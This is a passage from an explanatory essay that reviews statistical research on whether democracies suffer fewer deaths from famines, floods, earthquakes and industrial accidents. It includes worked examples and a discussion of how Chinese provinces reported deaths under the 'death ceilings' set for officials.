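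The difference in severity looks larger, with an average of 43,000 deaths per famine in democracies and 82,000 in the other countries. But a few huge famines dominate both averages. Bangladesh in 1974 accounts for 1.5 million deaths, about 70% of the total outside democracies. Bangladesh had held a multiparty election the year before, though de Waal considers it to have been democratic in name only. If Plümper and Neumayer had coded it as a democracy, the result would have reversed, with averages of about 189,000 deaths in democracies and 25,000 elsewhere.

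The regression is more informative because it also controls for income, civil war, population, the share of people affected and food aid. Each extra point on Freedom House's seven-point scale of political rights was associated with about half as many predicted deaths (coefficient -0.77, e<sup>-0.77</sup> ≈ 0.46). With Polity scores the effect was weaker, at about 14% fewer deaths per point on a 21-point scale, and it lost statistical significance in a simpler version of the model.

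Food aid also helped more in democracies. As aid and the share of the population in need rose together, predicted deaths fell about four times as strongly in democracies as in autocracies. Plümper and Neumayer expected this because aid lets a government feed the hungry without taxing everyone else, and because autocrats divert more of it to their supporters. Without aid, however, their model predicts many famine deaths in democracies too. That fits both Bihar, where American grain provided much of the relief, and Malawi in 2002, where donors held back aid.

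Two features of the test probably make democracies look less successful than they are. It omits North Korea because data on other variables were unavailable, although the country's famine in the late 1990s killed at least 600,000 people by the lower estimates. The test also holds constant the share of people affected by a crisis, so it does not measure any success democracies have in preventing people from needing help.

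A later test applied nearly the same method to 102 low- and middle-income countries from 1972 to 2006 (2,905 country-years) and also linked political rights with fewer famine deaths. It then added the World Bank's measures of governance, which were available for fewer than 500 country-years. Among both democracies and autocracies, countries with less corruption and more effective governments had fewer famine deaths, so state capacity seems to matter in both.

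These two tests cover largely the same years and take most of their death counts from the same database, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Another comparison, using different models and measures of famine, found no systematic link between regime type and famine. The statistical evidence that democracies have fewer famine deaths is reasonably good, but it depends on how researchers define and model famine.

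De Waal's *Famine in the Dark* gives some simpler support for a difference in severity. He plotted famines against V-Dem's score for freedom of expression. Among the disputed countries he examined, every famine at a score of 0.5 or more killed fewer than 100,000 people, except the one in southern Sudan. Across the larger dataset, few famines struck countries that scored above their regional average. Nearly all of those that did struck either a state too weak to act or a minority that the government or its opponents had targeted.

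### How little a record of zero can prove

In an essay for the World Peace Foundation, Hueberli counted 22 famines and severe food crises in Africa since independence, over about 2,500 country-years. Thirteen happened under closed autocracies, eight under electoral autocracies, one under an electoral democracy, and none under a liberal democracy. He concludes that liberal democracies have a perfect record.

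However, Africa has had very few liberal democracies, and a count of famines means little without the number of country-years in each class. Hueberli gives only the total, so the split in this table is an assumption chosen to show how the calculation works.

| Regime class | Famines | Assumed country-years | Famines per 100 country-years | Famines expected at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
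| Closed autocracy | 13 | 1,100 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| Electoral autocracy | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| Electoral democracy | 1 | 350 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Liberal democracy | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.4 |

The average rate is 22 famines in 2,500 country-years, or 0.0088 per country-year. If liberal democracies were as prone to famine as the average African country, we would expect 50 × 0.0088 = 0.44 famines in their 50 country-years. When events are rare and independent, the chance of seeing none is e<sup>-0.44</sup>, or about 64%. So we would probably see no famines even if liberal democracy gave no protection. With 100 country-years instead of 50, the chance would still be 41%. It would take about 340 famine-free country-years to reduce the chance to 5%.

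Combining the two democratic classes gives a slightly better test. On the assumed split, they would have had 3.5 famines at the average rate, but they had one. The chance of one or none is about 13%. This result depends heavily on the real split, because if African democracies had supplied 600 country-years instead of 400, the chance would fall to about 3%, which most researchers would take seriously. Even these percentages overstate the evidence, because successive years in the same country are not independent.

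The count also includes crises that the IPC would put in Phase 4, one step below famine. A stricter definition would leave even fewer events to compare.

War also complicates the comparison, because 17 of the 22 crises happened during conflicts. The World Peace Foundation's *Natural Disasters and Man-made Famines* finds that armed conflict was the main trigger of 36 famines between 1870 and 2025, compared with 16 for climate and other natural causes. If liberal democracies had fewer famines because they had fewer civil wars, then elections and newspapers might have done little to stop a famine during a war. But if democracy makes civil war less likely, comparing only peaceful countries would hide part of its effect.

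### Victims who do not vote for the government responsible

In several of the worst exceptions, the people who starved had little or no vote in choosing the government that could have helped them.

Colonial famines are the largest group of possible counterexamples. Britain had an elected parliament and a free press when famine killed a million people in the Central Provinces and Bombay in 1899–1901, and again during the Bengal famine of 1943, but Indian villagers could not vote for that parliament. Sen's claim leaves colonies out, and Our World in Data classifies them separately. Excluding them is fair when testing whether self-governing democracies feed their citizens, but the result is then not evidence that democracies avoid causing famine among people they rule elsewhere.

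Sudan, by contrast, was an independent country. It held competitive elections in 1986 and had a free press, but the civil war prevented voting in most southern constituencies. Myhrvold-Hanssen adds that the press largely ignored the south. Plümper and Neumayer put the 1988 famine there at 250,000 deaths, about two-thirds of all the famine deaths they record in democracies. The United States governed St Lawrence Island when the famine there occurred, but the Yupik people who lived on the island had little contact with the mainland.

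In August 2025 the IPC reported a famine in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City, and said more than half a million people in the Gaza Strip faced catastrophic hunger. Israel was at war with Hamas and controlled the crossings through which food entered. Its foreign ministry denied that there was a famine and said the report relied on false information from Hamas. In December, after a ceasefire had allowed more aid in, the IPC found that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

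Israel has competitive elections and newspapers that criticise the government, but Palestinians in Gaza do not vote in those elections, and Israel barred foreign journalists from entering the territory independently. If the IPC was right, Sen's claim still holds in its strict form, because the people who starved were not citizens of the democracy that controlled their food supply. In the terms of *The Logic of Political Survival*, they were outside the government's winning coalition. The government could lose votes over their hunger only if Israeli voters objected on their behalf.

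## Deaths from earthquakes, floods and storms

A famine takes months to develop, so a government can still prevent it after the harvest has failed. An earthquake or flash flood can kill thousands of people within minutes, so a government has to enforce building codes and repair dams beforehand. This means spending money on a danger that voters can't yet see. Sen's argument implies that leaders have less reason to do this than to relieve a famine that is already in the newspapers.

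### Income, democracy and the death toll

Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, used the EM-DAT disaster database to study annual deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Richer countries had about as many disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths, which Kahn attributed to greater accountability and less corruption. The result for democracy was only of borderline statistical significance.

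If low corruption explains much of democracies' advantage, we need to know how much remains among countries with equally good administrations. The 2016 working-paper version of *Gimme Shelter* gives an idea of the size, using data on 125 countries and 1,958 country-years. It measures how many people an average disaster affected, meaning those who urgently needed things like food, shelter or medical care, and this number doesn't always move with deaths. With no other variables in the model, each extra point on a 10-point democracy scale went with about 36% fewer people affected (coefficient -0.448, e<sup>-0.448</sup> ≈ 0.64). The paper gives 56.5%, but that is the increase a coefficient of +0.448 would imply.

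The effect of democracy shrank to about 13% per point, and was barely statistically significant, when the model also included the quality of government, income, population and the number of disasters. The effect of the quality of government almost disappeared, but a country with twice the income still had about 39% fewer people affected. Part of the original 36% was therefore probably due to democracies being rich, although some of that wealth may be a result of democracy.

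Tol lists seven studies that found democracies less vulnerable to disasters, two of them about ancient societies. His own results are much less favourable to democracies. In the EM-DAT disaster database, he found that democracies lost a larger share of their population. When he switched to hazards detected by instruments and looked only at those that killed someone, regime type made no difference to the death rate except in storms, where autocracies did better. When he also counted events that killed no one, democracies did better in earthquakes. Tol suspects that Japan, a rich democracy with many earthquakes, may explain results like this.

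These results conflict partly because the samples differ, since EM-DAT leaves out hazards that did little harm. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting from a list of hazards and counting the deaths from each one.

### What a study of 2,225 floods found

Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues (2025), in *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding*, did this for floods between 2000 and 2018. They used a database that matches reports of floods to satellite images of the flooded land. It includes floods that killed nobody, which made up more than half of those they studied. They counted a flood that crossed a border as a separate event in each country, which gave them 2,225 events. The death counts came from news reports, governments and aid organisations.

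For each flood, they estimated how many people lived in the flooded area. They also recorded how severe the flood was, how long it lasted and whether a tropical storm had caused it, along with how rugged the land was and how rich and developed the area was. They then added one of six political measures at a time:

- two for democracy: whether citizens can choose their government and speak freely, and whether all social groups have equal access to public services;
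- two for the quality of institutions: how effective the government is, and whether officials apply the law impartially;
- two for armed conflict: recent battle deaths in the country, and battle deaths in and around the flooded area in the previous 12 months.

Political institutions change slowly and are correlated with income, so Vesco and colleagues relied mainly on prediction instead of an ordinary regression. They fitted their models to 1,914 floods from 2000 to 2014 and checked how well each model predicted deaths in 311 floods from 2015 to 2018. A political measure that improves predictions for the later floods probably contains real information about who dies.

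Including armed conflict improved the predictions most. The two models with conflict did best on the floods the researchers used to fit them, and on the later floods they ranked at the top along with the model that included government effectiveness. Accountability also improved the predictions, and was the best predictor for a large share of the earlier floods. But the differences between the models without conflict were small and uncertain, and whether democracy or institutional quality ranked higher depended on the details of the analysis.

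War can make a flood deadlier by destroying roads and clinics, driving people from their homes and keeping relief workers out. It also stops governments from maintaining dams and other protections. In September 2023, heavy rain from Storm Daniel burst dams above the Libyan city of Derna, and the flood may have killed more than 10,000 people. Experts blamed years of civil war and neglect of the dams as well as the rain.

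Democracy and institutional quality had little effect on the median flood, ranked by deaths, but a larger effect on the deadliest floods. No government can save lives in a flood that would have killed nobody anyway. Suppose two countries each have ten floods. In both, six floods kill no one and three kill five people each. The tenth kills 50 people in the first country and 2,000 in the second. The median is zero in both countries, but the averages are 6.5 and 201.5 deaths. If good institutions mainly keep severe floods from killing very large numbers of people, comparing typical floods will miss nearly all of their benefit.

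Vesco and colleagues illustrated how much politics might matter by predicting deaths in the 311 later floods as if every country had New Zealand's 2018 political scores. With each flood, its location and the country's income unchanged, the average predicted death toll fell from about 93 per flood to 48.

The reduction of almost half can't be attributed to democracy alone, because the experiment also gave every country New Zealand's peace and competent administration. When the researchers changed one measure at a time, the reduction ranged from 4% to 48%. The proportion between the two averages is more reliable than the averages themselves, which may well both be too high, because the floods of 2015–18 were on average only a tenth as deadly as the earlier floods the model was based on. Vesco and colleagues call the exercise stylised and warn of considerable uncertainty.

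They also think their estimate understates the effect of politics, for two main reasons. First, good governments build flood defences and keep people from settling in dangerous places, but the model holds the number of exposed people constant and so leaves out these benefits. Second, when a flood crossed a border, the records gave only a total death toll, which the researchers divided between countries according to how many people were exposed in each. If a flood killed 100 people and exposed equal numbers in a well-run country and a badly run one, they assigned 50 deaths to each, even if nearly all the victims were in the second. More than half of the events came from such floods.

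Missing deaths in closed societies could also hide part of the effect. Other problems could bias the result in either direction. The period is short and very deadly floods are rare, so a few events strongly influence the model's estimates of extremes. Better predictions don't prove causation either. As a further check, the researchers compared each country with itself over time, and the political measures still had an effect. But in Tol's analysis, regime type stopped mattering under a similar test. The two analyses used different hazards, periods and measures of democracy, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the disagreement.

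The study could not establish which political reform would save the most lives, apart from ending armed conflict. The researchers' article for PRIO presents Bangladesh as a success for capable and accountable government. When Cyclone Amphan struck in 2020, the authorities evacuated millions of people in time, and far fewer people died than in comparable earlier storms. But V-Dem classed Bangladesh as an electoral autocracy that year, so the case is better evidence for early warning and competent administration than for competitive elections.

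### When a disaster costs a leader power

If democracies protect people better, their leaders presumably have more to lose when people die. Quiroz Flores and Smith tested this in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters* (2013). Based on winning coalition theory, they predicted that mass deaths would hurt a leader who depends on many supporters much more than one who depends on a few.

An autocrat still has reason to fear a disaster, because it can make protest easier. People in an autocracy may want to protest but have no safe way to organise. A disaster can bring together in camps thousands of angry people with little to lose, while weakening the police and army. Once enough people are protesting, the state can no longer punish each of them.

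Quiroz Flores and Smith think this is why Myanmar's military government made no effort to evacuate people before Cyclone Nargis struck in 2008, and why the army was forcing survivors out of makeshift camps, schools and monasteries within a week. They also contrast the Chinese government's responses to two earthquakes. It mounted a large relief operation in 2008 in Sichuan, a politically and economically important province, but gave only half-hearted help to remote Qinghai in 2010. Even in Sichuan, the state had not protected people before the earthquake. Thousands of children died there in badly built schools, and *Gimme Shelter* describes how Chinese reporting concentrated on the rescuers and left out the failure to enforce building codes.

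For the statistical test, they combined EM-DAT's disaster records with data on 1,111 leaders between 1961 and 2004. They scored the size of each winning coalition from 0 (typical of military regimes) to 1 (which includes the democracies of Western Europe). They then estimated how disasters and deaths changed a leader's risk of losing office in a given year, controlling for the leader's age and the country's income, growth and population.

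The following table applies their coefficients to a year with five disasters, more than occur in about 90% of country-years. Each figure is the change in the leader's risk of losing office compared with a year without disasters.

| Deaths in the five disasters | Smallest coalitions | Largest coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +21% | -7% |
| 100 | +26% | +30% |
| 10,000 | +31% | +80% |

For autocrats, nearly all the extra risk of losing office comes from the disaster itself, and the small increase with the number of deaths is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For democratic leaders, the number of deaths matters most. A disaster that kills nobody makes them slightly safer, perhaps because it gives them a chance to look competent and hand out aid, but one that kills 10,000 people nearly doubles their risk. The percentages are relative to different baselines, since democratic leaders are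 much more likely than autocrats to lose office in any year.

The pattern for protests was similar but weaker. Each extra disaster raised the number of anti-government protests in autocracies by about 2%, and more deaths led to more protests in democracies. The result for democracies disappeared in statistical models designed for count data.

The estimate for 10,000 deaths also rests on very few cases, because only about one democratic country-year in 480 had a toll that high. If autocracies conceal deaths, EM-DAT's figures for them will be inaccurate, which could make it hard to detect a real link between deaths and autocrats losing power. Concealment would not explain why disasters themselves endanger autocrats, though, and it would suggest that those leaders expect the true figure to hurt them.

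### Democracy with and without a capable state

A democratic leader who will lose office over disaster deaths still needs officials who can prevent them. *Gimme Shelter* argues that democracy creates demand for protection and a capable administration supplies it, so neither does much to reduce deaths without the other.

The paper tested this by letting the effect of democracy vary with the quality of government, an index of corruption, law and order, and the competence of the bureaucracy. The index runs from 0 to 10. The estimated effect of one extra point of democracy is

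effect on log(people affected) = 0.471 - 0.106 × quality of government.

At a quality score of 2, this comes to 0.259, or about 30% more people affected per disaster for each extra point of democracy. At a score of 8, it comes to -0.377, or about 31% fewer. The evidence that democracy helps is clear only above a score of about 6, roughly Poland's level, which 22% of the sample exceeded. Below about 3, Bangladesh's level, more democratic countries did worse, but only 8% of the sample scored that low. For the remaining 70%, the estimates show no clear difference between more and less democratic countries.

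The paper suggests why a badly run democracy might do worse than a badly run autocracy. Both are likely to have unsafe buildings, but an autocrat who fears for the regime's legitimacy may mount a strong emergency response, as China's government did after the Sichuan earthquake. Haiti had no sound building codes or proper inspections before its 2010 earthquake, and a weak administration like Haiti's can't organise an effective evacuation or rescue either. Where the state is corrupt, a higher democracy score may also just mean that the country holds elections, not that it protects people more fairly.

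The most puzzling result is that, among the least democratic 30% of countries, those with better government had more people affected by each disaster. Perhaps capable autocracies build shelters and hospitals mainly for favoured groups, as the paper's theory suggests. But "affected" refers to people who needed help, not deaths, and an efficient administration may register more of them, so we can't be sure that these countries protect people less well. The measure of democracy is also unusually broad. It includes equal access to health care and education, so a country with competitive elections can score badly, though the result held with a narrower measure.

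Quiroz Flores and Smith conclude that more people die where coalitions are small, but their coefficients suggest that this too depends on a country's income and population. For a country of 10 million people with the average number of disasters and an income of $11,000 per person, the model predicts about 25% fewer deaths with the largest coalition than with the smallest. At $1,000 it predicts about 25% more, and at around $2,800 it predicts no difference. The estimates are even less favourable to democracies in more populous countries. They are rough, but they fit the idea that elections save lives only where the government has the means to respond. Wealth reduced deaths in countries with large coalitions and had no significant effect in those with small ones.

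These results in both papers come from comparing different countries. Comparisons of each country with itself over time showed no significant effect of democracy in either paper. Dams and building codes last for decades, so a change of regime would take a long time to affect the death toll, but the papers still don't show that these countries became safer as they became more democratic.

### Why rare hazards get little preparation

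Even a capable democracy may not prepare for a hazard that seldom occurs. In *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention* (2011), Philip Keefer, Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper found that governments invest more in earthquake safety where earthquakes are common, so an earthquake of a given strength kills fewer people there.

A hypothetical example shows why. Two countries could each spend $40 million a year on enforcing a strict building code, which would save 8,000 lives in a major earthquake. Country A has one every 25 years and country B one every 1,000 years. The code would save an average of 320 lives a year in A, at $125,000 each, but only 8 a year in B, at $5 million each. If B is poor, it could probably save more people by spending the money on clinics. Its weak preparation would be a reasonable choice, even though the deaths in an earthquake would look like proof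 of negligence.

The political incentive is also weaker where the hazard is rarer. A leader with a four-year term has about a 15% chance of facing a major earthquake in A and a 0.4% chance in B. Mass deaths might nearly double a democratic leader's risk of losing office, but a major earthquake in B is so unlikely during one term that this risk would hardly affect a budget. The leader would have to pay for the code now, and a successor centuries later would get the benefit. This reasoning applies to both democracies and autocracies.

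Politics still affects how well a country uses its experience. *Gimme Shelter* cites Keefer and his co-authors as finding that democracies and countries with little corruption are, on average, better prepared for earthquakes. They also found more deaths in autocracies whose ruling parties are weakly organised. This may be because a well-organised party expects to outlast its current leader and so has a reason to prepare for the next earthquake.

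A free press helps mainly after something has gone wrong. In Turkey, newspapers called the government's emergency planning incompetent after a series of disasters in the 1990s, and the authorities responded more efficiently to the Bingöl earthquake in 2003. In New Orleans, press conferences revealed how badly prepared the local authorities had been, but only after Hurricane Katrina. Journalists can make the next disaster less deadly where a hazard returns every few years, but this is less likely where it returns once in many generations, because almost nobody alive will have seen the last failure.

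Voters could make up for this by rewarding leaders who prepare, but American voters don't seem to. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra reported in 2009 that voters reward spending on relief and ignore spending on preparedness. People can see relief and know who sent it, but when a levee holds, few voters will connect the absence of a flood with a budget vote ten years earlier.

The estimates of Quiroz Flores and Smith imply a similar reward for relief. If a democratic leader's flood defences stop five floods before they harm anyone, those floods never enter EM-DAT and the leader's risk of losing office stays the same. If another democratic leader neglects the defences and five floods drive people from their homes, but everyone is rescued, the estimates imply that this leader's risk falls by about 7%. The strategy is dangerous because the advantage disappears once about two people have died, but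 the example shows how a government can gain more from managing a disaster well than from preventing it.

Relief can also go where it wins the most votes. Quiroz Flores and Smith cite American research showing that presidents declare disasters more often in electorally important states, and that news coverage partly determines which disasters get relief. After hurricanes in Florida, storm intensity explained only about 49% of the variation in aid, and much of the rest depended on political loyalties and turnout. Voters can also misplace blame. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that voters regularly punish governments for droughts, floods and even shark attacks. If leaders expect to be blamed however well they prepare, they have less reason to prepare.

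However, elections can encourage preparedness even if voters don't notice it. If voters punish leaders for deaths, a leader who expects a flood before the next election has good reason to repair the levees. This incentive may be enough to protect people from hazards that return every few years, but it gives almost no protection against hazards that a leader can reasonably expect never to face.

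## How often industrial accidents happen under each regime

Governments can influence industrial accidents far more than earthquakes or storms, so if regime type affects how often catastrophes happen, and not just how many people they kill, the effect should be easiest to find in these accidents. Researchers have studied them much less than famines or floods, and few of the studies use regime type as the main variable. Most focus on corruption, trade or economic policy, and treat democracy as a side issue or leave it out.

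### More recorded disasters where citizens have more voice

Tselios and Tompkins cover the most countries, using EM-DAT data on 224 of them from 1960 to 2016. They looked at natural and technological disasters separately. The technological class includes transport accidents, such as plane crashes and sunken ferries, as well as explosions and gas leaks. For each country-year they recorded only whether EM-DAT listed at least one disaster. It listed a technological disaster in about 20% of country-years.

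Their nearest measure of regime type is the World Bank's index of "voice and accountability", which rates how far citizens can choose their government and speak freely, and whether the media are free. Scores run from about -2.5 to 2.5. The index begins in 1996, so this part of their analysis covers only the last 21 years of their data.

In comparisons of each country with itself over time, an extra point on the index was associated with about 51% higher odds of a technological disaster (coefficient 0.413, e<sup>0.413</sup> ≈ 1.51). For a country with a 20% chance of having one in a given year, the chance would rise to about 27%. Neither this estimate nor those for the World Bank's other ratings, such as government effectiveness and the rule of law, were statistically significant. Some measures of regional self-government did have significant effects. Countries with autonomous regions had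 fewer technological disasters, while countries whose regional governments had more authority had more.

For natural disasters, an extra point of voice was associated with about 55% higher odds, but this was only borderline significant. The association was clearer when the comparison also included differences between countries (48% higher odds), and it was largest for floods and storms, where the odds more than doubled. Taken literally, these results mean that floods become more common when people gain a free press and a vote.

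A more likely explanation is that a free press reports more of them, since EM-DAT relies heavily on news reports. Tselios and Tompkins list New Zealand, Switzerland and Canada among the countries with a high recorded probability of disaster, and Turkmenistan, Eritrea and Syria among those with a low one. Eritrea is unlikely to be better protected than Switzerland. Tol's results from instrument records also fit this explanation.

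Part of the effect could still be real. A country that gains political freedom quickly may lose its old inspection system, or grow so fast that people build on flood plains. Elected governments may also be more willing to declare an emergency, which would put more events in EM-DAT. Looking only at disasters that killed hundreds of people, which are hard to hide anywhere, could help separate these explanations. If the effect of voice disappeared in those cases, it would probably come from reporting. Tselios and Tompkins did not run this test. They suspect that the governance ratings are poor, but the disaster records may be just as much of a problem.

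Incomplete reporting is a bigger problem for industrial accidents than for floods. Satellites can detect a flood, but only the workers, the manager and a few officials may know about a fire inside a factory compound. Suppose a country has four serious factory accidents a year and the press reports half of them, so the database shows two. The country then becomes more democratic and improves its inspections, and accidents fall to three a year, but the press now reports 90% of them. The database shows an average of 2.7 a year, a rise of 35%, even though the actual number has fallen by 25%. A null result for technological disasters could therefore hide a benefit of democracy, although it could also mean that there is none.

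### Corruption

In *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters*, Yamamura (2011) compared the number of technological disasters in EM-DAT for 98 countries with ratings of corruption between 1984 and 2008. He proposed two ways corruption causes accidents. Officials may sell licences to unqualified people, such as badly trained pilots. They may also spend public money on big new projects, which offer more chances for bribes, instead of maintaining existing roads and power lines.

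In the raw data, the more corrupt countries had 2.58 technological disasters a year, compared with 1.17 in the less corrupt ones. Yamamura controlled for income, population, trade, the size of government and industry's share of the economy, along with fixed differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year. After these controls, each point of improvement on a six-point scale was still associated with about 9% fewer disasters using one corruption index and 19% fewer using another.

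He also tried to rule out a third factor that causes both corruption and accidents by using only the part of corruption that a country's legal tradition and its share of Catholics could predict. The estimates rose to between 56% and 92% fewer disasters per point. At the upper end, a two-point improvement would prevent more than 99% of disasters, which is hard to believe. The method works only if legal tradition and religion affect accidents through corruption alone, and they could easily be linked to accidents through, for example, labour law or the kinds of industry a region has.

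Yamamura left democracy out of these models, reasoning that his controls for fixed differences between countries would capture it. Those controls capture it only for countries whose regime stayed the same, and his sample includes Hungary, Chile, South Korea and Indonesia, which all became democracies during the period. Some of what he attributes to corruption could therefore be an effect of democratisation. Better reporting in the new democracies could also have hidden part of the benefit of cleaner government.

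Tselios and Tompkins used one of the same corruption indices and found no significant effect on technological disasters. Their estimate had the opposite sign, with more disasters where corruption was lower. The difference may come from how they measured the outcome. Their yes-or-no variable has the same value for a year with one accident as for a year with 71, the highest number in Yamamura's data. Their method also has to leave out any country where that value never changes. This would almost certainly exclude China, which averages more than ten technological disasters a year, so the analysis would miss a large part of the subject.

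### Economic policy and sanctions

Economic policy may matter as much as corruption. In *Pro-Market Policies and Major Industrial Disasters* (2018), Blanton and Peksen found that major industrial disasters were more likely in countries with more liberal economies, using data on 127 countries from 1981 to 2011. Both "business-friendly" regulation and openness to foreign trade and capital contributed to this. They had found a similar result for 137 countries from 1971 to 2012 in *Dying for Globalization?* (2017).

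One objection is that open economies attract factories, and more factories have more accidents. The earlier paper partly answers this, because policies such as removing trade barriers had a stronger effect than the actual flows of trade and investment. If accidents rose only because there was more industry, we would expect the flows to matter at least as much. Yamamura's results are less clear, because countries that traded more had fewer technological disasters with his full set of controls, but more without the controls for worldwide yearly changes.

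These findings complicate any comparison of regimes, because autocracies as well as democracies adopt pro-market policies, as Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship did in Chile. A democracy that deregulates industry could lose some of the safety that voters and newspapers would otherwise provide, and a study that ignored economic policy would wrongly attribute the extra accidents to democracy.

*Do sanctions spell disaster?* (McLean and Whang, 2020) treats regime type as central to how economic sanctions affect industrial accidents. Sanctions reduce production, which leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong, but they also reduce companies' revenue, which may lead them to spend less on safety. Suppose a refinery runs 30% fewer hours and cuts its maintenance so much that the risk per hour rises by 60%. It will have 12% more accidents (0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12). If inspectors force it to keep up most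 of the maintenance, so that the risk per hour rises by only 10%, it will have 23% fewer (0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77). The result depends on whether the government enforces its rules when companies are short of money.

McLean and Whang found that accident damage rose under sanctions in non-democracies but not in democracies. They argue that elected governments have more reason to prevent such damage because citizens can remove them more easily. This is the strongest cross-national evidence that regime type affects industrial safety. It is also harder to explain by differences in reporting, since hiding a constant share of accidents would not by itself produce an increase when sanctions begin.

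However, states often impose sanctions on governments that are already at war or in crisis, and sanctions on autocracies may be harsher than those on democracies, so the two groups may not have suffered the same shock. Damage also depends on both how often accidents happen and how severe they are, so the result could mean that accidents became more common or that each one did more harm.

### Accidents per unit of output

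EM-DAT lists 1,054 industrial disasters between 1995 and 2021, of which 720 (68%) happened in Asia, 107 in Europe and 94 in the Americas. About half were explosions, but the total also includes a mass food poisoning in Japan. We can learn little from these regional counts about how often accidents happen under each regime, because Asia has both democracies such as Japan and closed autocracies such as China and Vietnam. Even if all of Asia had one kind of government, we would need to know its share of the world's hazardous industry to compare accident rates.

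| Asia's assumed share of hazardous industry | Asia's accident rate compared with the rest of the world |
|---|---|
| 33% | 4.3 times as high |
| 50% | 2.2 times as high |
| 68% | the same |

The shares in this table are hypothetical, and the true share changed a great deal between 1995 and 2021 as manufacturing moved to China. Depending on the share, the same 720 accidents could mean that Asian industry is very dangerous or no more dangerous than industry elsewhere.

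Accident rates are easier to compare in coal mining, because countries record how much coal they produce. In 2007, China reported 3,598 deaths in its coal mines, about 106 times the 34 reported in the United States. But China mined 41% of the world's coal and the United States 18%, so Chinese mines were about 46 times as deadly per ton. Differences in income, geology and machinery must explain part of that gap.

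The choice of denominator also affects the answer. Suppose two countries each mine 100 million tons of coal. One does it by hand with 100,000 miners, of whom 100 die, and the other uses machines and 10,000 miners, of whom 10 die. The second country has a tenth as many deaths per ton but the same number per miner. Deaths per ton measure how many people die to produce the coal, while deaths per miner are a better guide to how carefully the mines are run.

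Dividing by output can also hide deaths that result from a government's decision to expand production. If a regime doubles its chemical production in five years by approving every plant that a local official proposes, its deaths per ton may stay the same while twice as many people die. The total is therefore the right measure of the harm done by a government's policies, even though the rate is the right measure of how safely a country runs its plants.

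Rich countries can also lower their own accident rate by moving dangerous work abroad. Beck (2016), in *The Risk Implications of Globalisation*, gives the example of Deutsche Kap-Asbestwerke, which dismantled its asbestos factory in Hamburg in the late 1970s and rebuilt it in Cape Town, where regulation was looser and unions weaker. This moved a hazardous plant from West Germany, a democracy, to apartheid South Africa. Comparing the two countries' accident rates would count the move in favour of democracy, although it did not make people safer overall.

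Beck also examined 105 major industrial disasters since 1971 and found consistently more deaths per incident in industrialising countries than in developed ones, though he warns that the historical data are unreliable. This comparison measures the severity of accidents rather than their frequency, and it separates countries by wealth more than by regime. He cites work that blames rapid industrialisation under weak or absent democratic institutions in India, Brazil and Mexico, but India was a democracy for nearly all of the period.

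### China's death ceilings

Some of these problems are smaller in studies of a single country, where the regime stays the same and researchers can study what changes officials' behaviour. China is the best-studied case, and most of the research concerns its coal mines. Chinese officials don't face competitive elections, but they depend on their superiors for promotion, and the central government has used this to make them care about safety.

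In 2004, China began to set "death ceilings" for each province, the maximum numbers of accidental deaths of various kinds for the year. Exceeding a ceiling harmed the promotion prospects of the province's officials. The aim was to reduce accidental deaths by 2.5% a year, according to *A safety incentive that creates unintended consequences* (2015), a post on the economics blog econlife. If China had kept this up until 2020, deaths would have fallen by a third. Twenty provinces also adopted a "No Safety, No Promotion" rule for some local officials.

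Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared the ceilings on accidental deaths with the deaths that provinces reported. Accidents are unpredictable and often kill several people at once, so an official who tries to stay below a ceiling of 100 and reports honestly will sometimes finish the year at 96 deaths and sometimes at 104. Over many provinces and years, totals just above the ceiling should be nearly as common as totals just below it. Fisman and Wang instead found a sharp drop just above the ceiling in every category of accidental death. Officials can't control accidents that precisely, which suggests that they manipulated the reports.

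Some of the improvement may still have been real. Suppose three provinces each had 110 deaths last year and now have a ceiling of 100.

| Province | Real deaths | Reported deaths | Real reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X improves its inspections | 99 | 99 | 10% |
| Y hides 11 deaths | 110 | 99 | 0% |
| Z improves its inspections a little and hides 5 deaths | 104 | 99 | 5% |

All three provinces report the same number to the central government. A cluster of totals just below the ceiling means that some provinces are probably like Y or Z, but it doesn't show how many are, or how much of the reported decline is real. Fisman told the American Economic Association that anyone who sets such targets should expect inspectors to respond in both ways.

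Provinces that gave safety incentives to municipal officials as well as provincial ones reported larger falls in accidental deaths. Fisman and Wang take this as a sign that incentives work better when several levels of government share them. That is plausible, because municipal officials are closer to the mines and factories. But officials with more to lose also have a stronger motive to hide deaths, so we would expect larger reported falls whether safety improved or officials hid more deaths.

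They also checked whether provinces over-reported deaths. The deaths a province reports in one year affect its ceiling for the next, so a province that finished far below its ceiling might exaggerate its deaths to avoid a stricter one later. They found no sign of this, which suggests that officials were mostly concerned with staying under the current year's ceiling.

*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, by the same authors, has better evidence that some of the change was real. Workers were more likely to die at politically connected companies, and this difference was smaller in provinces where safety regulators had to meet targets to be promoted. Connected companies might have been better at hiding deaths, but the inspection records make this less likely. In years without a fatal accident, inspectors reported fewer major violations at connected companies than at others. In years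 with one, they reported violations at the same rate. Connections seem to have helped companies avoid the cost of safety rules before an accident, but not the consequences after a death. If so, regulators whose promotion was at risk had a reason to stop ignoring violations, and some workers probably survived as a result.

### Safer months and colluding officials

Chinese officials' attention to safety also varied with the political calendar. Each province's legislature holds a major annual meeting, when officials particularly want to avoid embarrassment. Nie, Jiang and Wang (2013), in *The impact of political cycle*, used monthly provincial data from 2000 to 2010 and found significantly fewer coal-mine accidents and casualties during these meetings. They argue that officials concentrated on economic growth for the rest of the year.

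The dip may have occurred because inspectors were stricter, mines slowed down or closed, or officials waited until after the meeting to report deaths. If mines closed, fewer miners died because less coal was mined, and deaths per ton may not have changed. If officials delayed their reports, reported deaths should jump in the following month. But if stricter inspection explains even part of the dip, officials knew how to make mines safer all year and usually put growth first.

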